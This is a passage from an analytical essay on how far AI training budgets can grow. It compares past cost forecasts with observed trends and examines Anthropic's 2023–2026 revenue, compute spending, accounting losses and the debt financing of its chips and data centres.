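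Chip prices were the smallest source of error. Carey's range contains the observed rate, Cotra's figure is slightly below it, and Lohn and Musser's fastest case matches it. Compute growth was the largest source of error for Carey and for Lohn and Musser, because both assumed a rate that was already out of date.

In Lohn and Musser's calculation, a training run costs as much as US GDP in June 2026. Correcting only the chip prices moves that date to May 2027. Leaving chip prices constant but assuming compute grows 5-fold a year instead of 11.5-fold moves it to late 2028. Also starting from GPT-3 in 2020, instead of from a $450 million run that never took place, moves it to late 2030. All the corrections together give a date around 2033.

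The record is less informative about willingness to pay. No known training run has come close to Carey's ceilings or to Cotra's 1% of GDP, so nobody knows whether developers would have stopped there. The forecasts that were most clearly wrong were too low, especially the superforecasters' $35 million. Lohn and Musser thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend $13 billion on a single model, and so far they have been right.

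### Why the ceiling depends on revenue

The basic argument is still sound, because costs cannot keep growing several-fold a year in an economy that grows by a few per cent. If the cost of the largest run grows by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it will reach Carey's $20 billion between mid-2028 and late 2029 and his $200 billion between 2030 and 2032. It would then reach Carey's private ceiling about six or seven years later than he calculated.

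The height of the spending ceiling also matters more now than it did in these forecasts. Raising the ceiling tenfold extended Carey's trend by 1.1 to 1.4 years, but at the observed growth rates it adds 1.8 to 2.6 years.

Carey based the private ceiling on Amazon's and Google's research budgets in 2017. OpenAI's R&D compute budget for 2026, at perhaps $25 billion, exceeds that ceiling, although it covers a year's work on many models. Up-front hardware costs are also approaching the ceiling. The hardware in the leading AI supercomputer cost $7 billion in March 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that this figure has doubled every year. At that rate, it would pass $20 billion in late 2026. OpenAI has no profits from online retail or search advertising, but it can spend this much because it has paying customers and investors expect many more.

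All these forecasters wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they could not know what people would pay for such models. Amodei and Hernandez came closest to identifying this factor when they noted in 2018 that companies already used most of their neural-network computing for inference, and could buy or repurpose much larger fleets of chips for training if the economic incentive was strong enough. By January 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026), AI companies' annual revenues totalled tens of billions of dollars, and they were building individual data centres that cost similar amounts.

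Measures of model performance are a poor substitute for revenue data. In a later brief, CSET estimated that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programming tasks a model solved from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would raise it to only about 80%, and $1 trillion would raise it to 90%. The brief reported early signs that these diminishing returns were slowing the growth of training runs. But a company might pay far more for a program that fails one time in ten than for one that fails one time in five.

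In Carey's exception, AI multiplies the output of the whole economy, but a private developer doesn't need that to keep paying for larger training runs. If its revenue grows as fast as its training costs, it can keep paying while GDP hardly changes. This can continue until AI revenue becomes a large part of the economy. After that, AI revenue can't grow much faster than the economy does.

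## Anthropic from 2023 to 2026: paying for compute out of revenue

Anthropic is the best test so far of whether a laboratory's revenue can keep up with its training costs, because it has had to publish its accounts. The main document is the prospectus for its share listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and added its third-quarter results in an amendment a week later.

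Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the company's prospectus. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026). Even if the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, or 11 times that of 2025. That would be the third year in a row of roughly tenfold growth.

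### Revenue, compute and cash

Compute spending also grew fast, but much more slowly than revenue. According to Parekh, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents five quarters later.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.00 | −$2.1 billion | −$1.5 billion |
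| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 | −$0.7 billion | +$3.9 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 | −$1.7 billion | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $0.48 | +$1.0 billion | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $0.58 | −$0.6 billion | – |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the $8.9 billion figure. The compute figures for early 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026 are approximate because they are calculated from Parekh's ratios and growth rates. The third-quarter figure comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a short analysis for Epoch AI.

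Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, by You's estimate, more than ten times its revenue that year. Its compute spending has since grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew faster, about elevenfold a year, so it overtook compute spending. But compute spending per dollar of revenue rose again in the third quarter, when compute spending grew by almost 80% and revenue by 47%.

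In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, even after paying for compute. The operating result was lower than the cash flow partly because Anthropic pays employees in shares, which counts as an expense but uses no cash. At the end of June the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments and had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, so on balance it had used less than $10 billion of investors' money.

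Revenue therefore covers the current compute bill, but Anthropic is raising far more money than that bill requires. Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of the year. In November, Anthropic completed its share listing at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). According to the split it gave when it set the price (Anthropic, 2026), the company sold about 1.1 billion shares for $91.6 billion before fees, and existing holders sold a small part of the stock. The money is for growth, since Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on compute, of which $70 billion falls due within a year.

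### Why the company reported an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Nearly all of the loss came from how accounting rules treat convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may exchange the loan for shares that are worth $1 billion when the loan is made. If the company's value then triples, those shares are worth $3 billion. A company that reports the loan at its current value must show a debt of $3 billion and record the $2 billion increase as a loss. A rise in the company's value therefore increases its reported loss, even though it has paid out no cash.

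This revaluation accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss, according to Parekh. Another $8.8 billion came from a similar revaluation of its agreements to sell such notes. Together these charges slightly exceed the net loss. The operating loss was only $693 million, and other income, probably mostly interest on the company's cash, more than made up for it. Existing shareholders bear the real cost of the notes, because they own a smaller part of the company once lenders exchange their notes for shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the lenders have in effect already made this exchange.

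Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion was also mostly an accounting charge. The Associated Press puts the charge for the first nine months at $94 billion. That implies about $22 billion for the third quarter if the figure covers only the notes, and about $13 billion if it also covers the agreements to sell them. Either amount is more than half of the quarter's loss.

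Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The donation charge took no cash, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The compute expense is the one that matters for training budgets. Anthropic rented about half of its compute that quarter at short notice, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its long contracts. If the short-term capacity had cost 12% less, Anthropic would not have had an operating loss.

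### How much of the compute serves customers

Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. On that estimate, Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers and earned $16.3 billion from them. If the rest of the compute went to R&D, it cost at least $6 billion, or 37 cents per dollar of revenue.

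The R&D share seems to have risen. It was about 60% in 2025 according to Epoch AI's figures, though these came from press reports, which may have defined R&D differently.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the same surplus per megawatt of electric power in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A data centre costs roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from serving its models. A laboratory can spend the difference on training. According to Dylan Patel, OpenAI lost money on every request when it served GPT-4 on an older generation of Nvidia chips, so this way of paying for research is quite new.

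The surplus determines how much research a laboratory can afford. Suppose inference has a gross margin of 75%, so compute takes 25 cents of each dollar customers pay. If a laboratory spends $100 on compute and uses $50 of it for inference, it earns $200, which covers all its compute and leaves $100 for staff and other costs. If it used only $25 for inference, it would earn $100, just enough to cover its compute.

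According to SmarterX, Amodei expects the industry to settle near the first case, with compute split evenly between training and inference and a margin of about 75%. Revenue in that case is $2 per dollar of compute, and Anthropic's was already $1.82 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had a higher margin than in the example, above 80%, and used a larger share of its compute for R&D. Its margin counts only compute costs, and the full margin is lower because serving customers also involves costs such as support staff.

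Those other costs limit how much of its revenue Anthropic can spend on training. Its operating expenses in the first half were about $17 billion, and compute was just over half of that. Staff, sales and everything else cost $8 billion, more than the company spent on R&D compute.

Most chips that run experiments can also serve customers, so Anthropic could move some from research to inference if it needed cash. It could then earn more within months if customers wanted the extra capacity, but it would have less compute for its next model.

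### Counting the profit on each model

An AI company can lose money every year even if each of its models makes a profit. Amodei made this argument to Stripe co-founder John Collison in August 2025, in the Cheeky Pint podcast episode *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. In his example, which Dubach repeats in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a company spends $100 million on training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. But in 2024 the company also spends $1 billion on training the next model, so it reports a loss of $800 million that year.

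The table continues the example on the same pattern and then supposes that training costs stop growing.

| Year | Revenue from the current model | Cost of training the next one | Company's result | Profit on the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion | – |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion | $1 billion |
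| 2026, if training costs stop growing | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion | $10 billion |

If each dollar of training brings in m dollars the next year and training costs grow by a factor of g, then:

company's result = (m − g) × last year's training cost

The models are profitable if m is greater than 1, but the company loses money whenever g is greater than m. Here m is 2 and g is 10, so losses grow tenfold a year. They disappear once training costs grow less than twofold a year. The calculation must use revenue net of the cost of serving customers; otherwise it overstates the models' profitability.

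Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of whether its models repay their training cost within a year, if all R&D compute counts as training and not just the final runs. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and earned only $386 million in 2024, so the 2023 models probably did not. If compute spending quadrupled in 2024, that year's bill was around $1.7 billion. Revenue in 2025 was $1.9 billion after subtracting about $2.7 billion for inference, which would have roughly covered that bill. But Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and its revenue after inference costs was at least $13 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

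On these figures, the argument was wrong or doubtful for Anthropic's early models but is right for its recent ones, at least if staff costs are left out. The finding for recent models rests on only one very good half-year.

Dubach raises a more serious problem with the last row of the table. A laboratory that stops training new models will soon face free models that are as good and much cheaper to use, so it could not collect the $10 billion for long. It therefore has to spend part of the next model's budget just to keep the revenue from current customers. In accounting terms, that part is maintenance, which a company can't avoid by choosing not to grow.

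Amodei has also spoken openly about the risk of paying for the next model before knowing what it will earn. Fortune (2026) reported him saying in February 2026 that building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years. Anthropic's revenue was then running at around $10 billion a year, and growing tenfold a year for two more years would bring it to $1 trillion. He said that if the company bought enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue and earned only $800 billion, there would be "no hedge on Earth" to save it. SmarterX quotes a similar warning from him that a company planning for tenfold growth goes bankrupt if it gets fivefold growth.

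His warning makes sense because the compute bill is fixed in advance. A hypothetical laboratory with $10 billion of revenue might expect $100 billion next year and order $60 billion of compute. If revenue grows only fivefold, which is still faster than almost any company in history has grown, the laboratory will be $10 billion short of its compute bill before it has paid any staff.

### A toy model of the compute feedback loop

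Epoch AI's researchers use the term compute feedback loop for the process by which better models earn more revenue, which buys more compute, which trains better models. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, treat it as one reason to watch AI revenue closely. How long the loop can keep budgets growing depends on how much extra revenue a larger budget brings in, as a simple invented model shows:

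next year's budget = c × (this year's budget)^e

Budgets are in billions of dollars. The exponent e measures the returns to a larger budget. With e = 0.8, a budget ten times larger makes the next budget only 6.3 times larger. The constant c stands for everything else, such as the number of customers and the share of revenue the laboratory reinvests in compute. The table uses c = 2 and starts from a budget of $1 billion.

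| Year | e = 0.8 | e = 1 | e = 0.8, with compute per dollar improving 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 8 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 16 | 32 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 32 | 93 |
| Long run | levels off at 32 | doubles every year | grows 3.8 times a year |

When e is below 1, each increase is proportionally smaller than the one before, and the budget approaches a limit of c^(1/(1−e)), which here is 2^5 = 32. When e is exactly 1, the budget keeps doubling. If e were above 1, growth would speed up.

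The first few years look much the same with e = 0.8 as with e = 1, so a short record of fast growth cannot rule out a limit. Doubling c from 2 to 4 raises the limit from $32 billion to about $1 trillion, and so does keeping c at 2 and raising e from 0.8 to 0.9. Nobody knows either number well enough to use the formula as a forecast.

In the last column, revenue depends on the amount of compute instead of the dollars spent, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. The budget then never levels off, and in the long run it grows by a factor of 1.4^(e/(1−e)) a year, or 1.4^4 = 3.8. If compute per dollar improved by only 1.2 times a year, that factor would fall to 2.1, and if it stopped improving, the budget would level off again. In this model, a hardware slowdown reduces both the compute each dollar buys and the revenue the laboratory has to spend. Better algorithms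 would have the same effect as better chips, so they could make up for a hardware slowdown.

Anthropic's compute spending grew about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, and the yearly growth factor did not fall. If e were 0.8 and everything else had stayed constant, the factor would have fallen by about 60%. But this is weak evidence that e is close to 1, because chips and algorithms also improved, and investors paid for much of the compute before 2026.

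The model also leaves out several things that could break the loop or keep it going:

- Investors and lenders can pay for a bigger budget before there is any revenue to support it, and they can stop paying while revenue is still growing.
- Revenue can grow without better models, because many potential customers have not yet started using the current ones. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow.
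- AI systems could speed up the research itself. Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to Rijo.
- A laboratory's revenue depends on its rivals' models as well as its own, so two laboratories that both double their budgets may each gain less than either would alone.
- The supply of chips is limited. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

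The last point may be the first to limit growth. A company whose spending grows 4 times a year in a market where output grows 2.5 times has to take a larger share from other buyers or pay higher prices. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that it is already paying higher prices for some of its compute. Chipmakers could try to expand faster, but Epoch AI notes that capital expenditure on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration would need dramatic changes in the economy.

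### The third quarter as a test of the loop

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7 times a year, more than enough to keep up with compute spending that grows 4 times a year. But growth within the third quarter may have been slower. Revenue for the quarter was $17.0 billion, an average yearly rate of $68 billion. According to a report cited by You and Bye, the run rate had already reached $65 billion by the end of July. If both figures measure the same thing, revenue grew by only about 4% to 8% a month after July, or 1.6 to 2.7 times a year. This is a rough inference, because companies calculate run rates in different ways.

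Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mostly on the quality of Anthropic's models compared with those of its rivals. Users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, some had problems with the data retention rules for Claude Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and expects growth to have picked up again in the fourth quarter. If his explanation is right, customers will still pay for better models but switch quickly to whichever company has them, which helped Anthropic early in 2026 and hurt it a few months later.

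Price cuts had a smaller effect. Nolan reported that lower prices on new model versions and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47% if customers had bought as much at the old prices. They probably would have bought less, so the true loss was probably smaller. Cheaper models can raise total revenue if usage increases enough.

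Open-weight models also put pressure on prices, because their developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. Companies that host such a model compete with one another and do not have to recover its training cost, so they can charge little more than the cost of the compute. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The average gap is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

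At the moment, a four-month lead is long enough for Anthropic to recover a model's cost. If a third of its compute went to serving customers in the second quarter, then at that quarter's rate the company takes in about $13 billion every four months after paying for inference. That is about twice what it spent on R&D compute in the first half of the year. The calculation is generous, because it ignores staff costs and treats all the revenue as coming from the newest models. It also depends on the present margin of over 80%, which cheap rivals would reduce.

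So far customers have not left for the cheaper models in large numbers. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, according to Rijo, so customers who were already paying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than 1,900 customers had each paid over $1 million in the previous twelve months. Many of them probably also use open-weight models for simpler work, and the figures don't show how much they would have spent if no cheap alternative existed.

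In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it expects growth to slow, possibly by a lot. The warning is weak evidence by itself, because companies have legal reasons to include such warnings, but arithmetic also suggests a slowdown. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for two more years after 2026, it would reach $5 trillion, about a sixth of US GDP.

### A temporary surge or a lasting pattern

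Anthropic's own growth rate is partly misleading, because some of its new revenue came from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI. You and Bye avoid this problem by adding the two companies together. Their combined revenue run rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, which is equivalent to about sevenfold growth a year. Very few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue have even doubled it in a year.

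You and Bye offer two readings of this acceleration. It may be a temporary surge that began around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when coding agents, which write and test software largely on their own, became good enough for everyday work. OpenAI had a similar surge after it launched ChatGPT. Its revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, to a rate of $1 billion a year, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. On this reading, revenue growth will fall to twofold and then to 50% a year as the market fills up, until the companies grow like other large technology firms.

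The other reading is that AI revenue does not follow the usual pattern, because each improvement opens up a new kind of work. Agents that can take on large projects, or office work outside programming, could each bring a surge like the one in 2026. Over a long period, a series of such surges would look like steady exponential growth. You and Bye think the answer depends partly on whether revenue has grown because the models improved or because more people started using them. User growth usually slows after a few years, but models can keep adding revenue as long as they keep improving.

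The two readings imply very different training budgets. If combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy. The industry would still be large even if the surge ended soon. You and Bye expect that if the two companies reach $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stops, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar business. But its revenue would no longer multiply every year, so training budgets that depend on it could not either.

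Anthropic's third quarter, which ended after You and Bye wrote their essay, fits a temporary surge somewhat better. The sevenfold pace of early 2026 clearly did not last at Anthropic. But if Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI gained at Anthropic's expense, the two companies' combined growth slowed less than Anthropic's did. Even a return to the threefold growth of 2024 would support budgets that grow 2.4 times a year, though not quite 3.5 times.

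## Anthropic's $50 billion data centre programme: borrowing against future revenue

In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI found in an August 2026 case study that lenders had since committed nearly the whole amount, with $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Companies created for the purpose, rather than Anthropic itself, borrowed the money. They will repay it from years of rent that Anthropic has promised to pay, either directly or through a middleman.

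### How Anthropic leases chips it could not buy

The chips are TPUs, which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of them, at a price roughly four times its yearly revenue when it announced the programme. The deal works in four steps:

1. Banks, insurers and investment funds, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, promise $34.5 billion to a new company called AI XPV Platform.
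2. The new company buys the racks of chips as they arrive, drawing the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years.
4. The company uses the lease payments to pay interest and repay the lenders, who have a claim on the racks if Anthropic stops paying.

Financiers call such a company a special purpose vehicle. It has no other business, so lenders need to assess only one lease and one set of machines. Drawing the money in stages also keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment lenders could claim.

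Leasing turns one huge purchase into a yearly bill. If the lease payments repaid the whole debt in equal yearly amounts at an average interest rate of 6%, Anthropic would pay about $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion over five years. The yearly payment would have been nearly a full year's revenue when Anthropic announced the programme, but it is about half of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

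The lenders take different levels of risk. The vehicle issued three classes of debt, and Apollo put in about $800 million of equity, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

| Class | Amount | Yearly interest | Place in the queue for repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Ahead of B | Yes |
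| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Ahead of B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | Last | No |

Broadcom promises to cover losses on the first two classes, which total $30 billion, but supplies none of that money. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a buyer for the racks, and it then pays the A1 and A2 lenders whatever they are still owed. In its June quarterly report, Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion.

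Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the vehicle owes $20 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $3 billion to the B lenders. If the racks sell for $12 billion, all of it goes to the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom pays them the other $8 billion, and the B lenders get nothing. If the racks sell for $21 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B lenders recover $1 billion.

### What Broadcom's backstop saves

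The A2 debt pays 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B debt, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of the backstop, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders and would have accepted a lower rate for that reason alone.

The saving also shrinks as the vehicle repays the debt. With equal yearly payments over five years, the saving would average about $430 million a year.

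The calculation may understate Broadcom's contribution in one respect, though, because it assumes that lenders would have bought all the debt at 8.5% without a backstop. They did buy $4.5 billion on those terms, but the total was more than six times as large, and they might not have bought all of it. The backstop opened the deal to insurers and other cautious lenders that need a strong company behind a loan, which probably mattered more than the interest rate.

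### Five data centres with Google's support

Anthropic gets the buildings and power for the chips through Fluidstack, a cloud company. At each of five sites, a developer set up a project company, which borrowed money to build the data centre. Fluidstack rents the finished building, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

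| Site | Developer | Power for computing equipment | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
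| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

The chips cost more than the buildings. The chip deal comes to as much as $34 million per megawatt, about three times the debt per megawatt on the data centres.

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent on each one when it is ready, under a ten-year lease. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The debt still pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than Broadcom's A2 lenders get. Epoch AI's researcher attributes this to possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. Lenders to a building project risk it being finished late, whereas chips can start earning rent soon after delivery.

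### How strong the evidence is

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders lent nearly $50 billion against Anthropic's future payments, even though the company has little history of profit, and $4.5 billion of that had no guarantor.

Epoch AI presents the programme as a test of whether investors would lend before Anthropic's revenue jumped, but its timing makes it a somewhat weaker test than it looks. The chip deal, which is more than two-thirds of the debt, closed only in June 2026 (李, 2026, *创纪录AI芯片融资启动分销*). Anthropic's revenue run rate had already passed $47 billion by May, so these investors were lending to a much larger company than the one that announced the programme.

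The guarantors also sell the products that the loans pay for. In a slump, Anthropic might default while used racks fetch little and Broadcom's own sales fall. Broadcom could easily survive one such loss. It expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, according to 财联社's *Anthropic上市文件披露：博通将提供最高420亿美元融资* (2026). But Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another investment firm, describe the June deal as the first in a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of the first deal, chips for 20 gigawatts would cost almost $700 billion. Bank of America's credit analysts estimated in August that Broadcom's guarantees could reach $370 billion, with losses of up to $42 billion in an extreme case, as 李 also reports. The rating agency S&P already counts this support when it adjusts Broadcom's debt, so a backstop uses up some of Broadcom's own limited capacity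 to borrow.

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards leasing its chips (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). The loan would take the form of convertible notes and could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for such leases over five years. Google has offered up to $20 billion in financing and Amazon up to $15 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic.

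Critics call this circular financing, a complaint also made about Nvidia's support for OpenAI. If Broadcom lends Anthropic the money to rent Broadcom's chips, on-time payments are little evidence that revenue from Anthropic's customers can cover the lease. Anthropic acknowledged a potential conflict of interest in its prospectus and warned that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due at once and restrict its use of the $42 billion. The loan might then be unavailable when Anthropic most needed it.

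The money is real, and Broadcom and Google have large profits and good reasons to spend them on keeping a customer growing. But their backing means that the loans partly reflect how much the two suppliers will risk, and only partly what independent lenders think of Anthropic.

### Chips as collateral

Lenders can recover money from the racks only if someone will buy them, and Cape Fear Advisors found no resale value for them in any of the companies' filings. As a rough estimate, if new chips offer 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, a two-year-old chip should sell for no more than about half its original price, because a buyer could get the same computation new for that amount. The table compares this estimate with a debt that the vehicle repays in equal yearly amounts at 6% interest.

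| Years after purchase | Debt still owed | Chip value if price-performance grows 1.4 times a year | Chip value if it grows 1.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 71% | 83% |
| 2 | 63% | 51% | 69% |
| 3 | 44% | 36% | 58% |
| 4 | 22% | 26% | 48% |

At the recent rate of hardware progress, the chips would be worth less than the debt for the first three years, and the lenders would rely on Anthropic's payments or Broadcom's money for full repayment. With slower progress, the chips would be worth at least as much as the debt throughout. A hardware slowdown would therefore make this kind of borrowing safer, but a developer would have to borrow more for the same growth in compute.

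These values assume a normal market. Computing capacity was so scarce in the third quarter of 2026 that Anthropic paid a premium for short-term contracts, and in such a market old chips may hold their value much better than the table suggests. But if Anthropic defaulted, it would probably be because demand for AI had fallen, and more than a gigawatt of used TPUs would come up for sale when few companies wanted them. No chip-backed loan of this size has been through a downturn, and the racks securing this one had only begun to arrive when Epoch AI wrote.

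### The $63 billion deal of October 2026

A much larger deal followed within three months of the case study. On 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone announced $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027 (Broadcom, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*, 2026). The structure is similar, with a new special purpose vehicle, a lease to Anthropic and support from Broadcom for the senior debt.

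Lenders are taking more of the risk on Anthropic than they did in June. Broadcom supports the senior debt, which is about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Nearly $20 billion lacks that support, compared with $4.5 billion in June, so the unsupported share has risen from 13% to 31%. Blackstone has committed about $9 billion of the unsupported amount, and the rest still needs buyers.

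If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has promised to pay the difference between 72.5% of the unpaid lease amount and what the racks sell for. For example, if $40 billion of lease payments were outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $29 billion minus $15 billion, or $14 billion.

The terms show that this debt has become more expensive. In June, lenders accepted 8.5% on debt without a backstop. In October, Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return of more than 10% (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*). The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because a total return can include fees and discounts as well as interest, and interest rates had generally risen. The June debt had started well, with banks quoting it at 100 to 100.5 cents on the dollar in July, according to 金融界's *博通(AVGO.US)创纪录350亿美元AI融资落地* (2026).

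The October deal nearly failed, according to Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reports summarised in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* (董, 2026). Some of the banks considered pulling out because they thought they would be paid too little for the risk. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, spent the final weekend negotiating with them and agreed to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses. Banks already held many AI loans they had been unable to sell, and some had sold loans at a discount to free up capital. Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell just $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, a smaller cloud company, even after roughly doubling the yield.

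Higher interest rates alone would not stop the borrowing. Most of each lease payment goes towards the price of the chips, so raising the rate on a $34.5 billion deal from 6% to 10% would add only about 11% to Anthropic's yearly bill. The danger is that lenders may already have lent AI companies as much as they want to. The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of the October debt as bonds, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. That sale will test demand better than the announcement did. Moody's, another rating agency, has warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time.

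Epoch AI's conclusion has held up so far. Lenders committed nearly twice as much in October as in June, and more of it came without a guarantee. But the close call suggests that financing is nearer to becoming a limit than it seemed in August.

### How much compute Anthropic has promised to pay for

The two chip deals are a small part of what Anthropic has signed. The first public version of its prospectus left the total blank, as Rijo points out, so journalists added up the contracts and got very different totals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives one total for cloud contracts and another that includes chip leases. Anthropic gave its own total in November and raised it eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

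| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud contracts | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion starting in 2026 and 2027, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts and chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September | Amended prospectus, 2 November |
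| $900.9 billion | The same, updated | Amended prospectus, 10 November |

The largest of these totals excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Including that amount would bring the total above $1 trillion.

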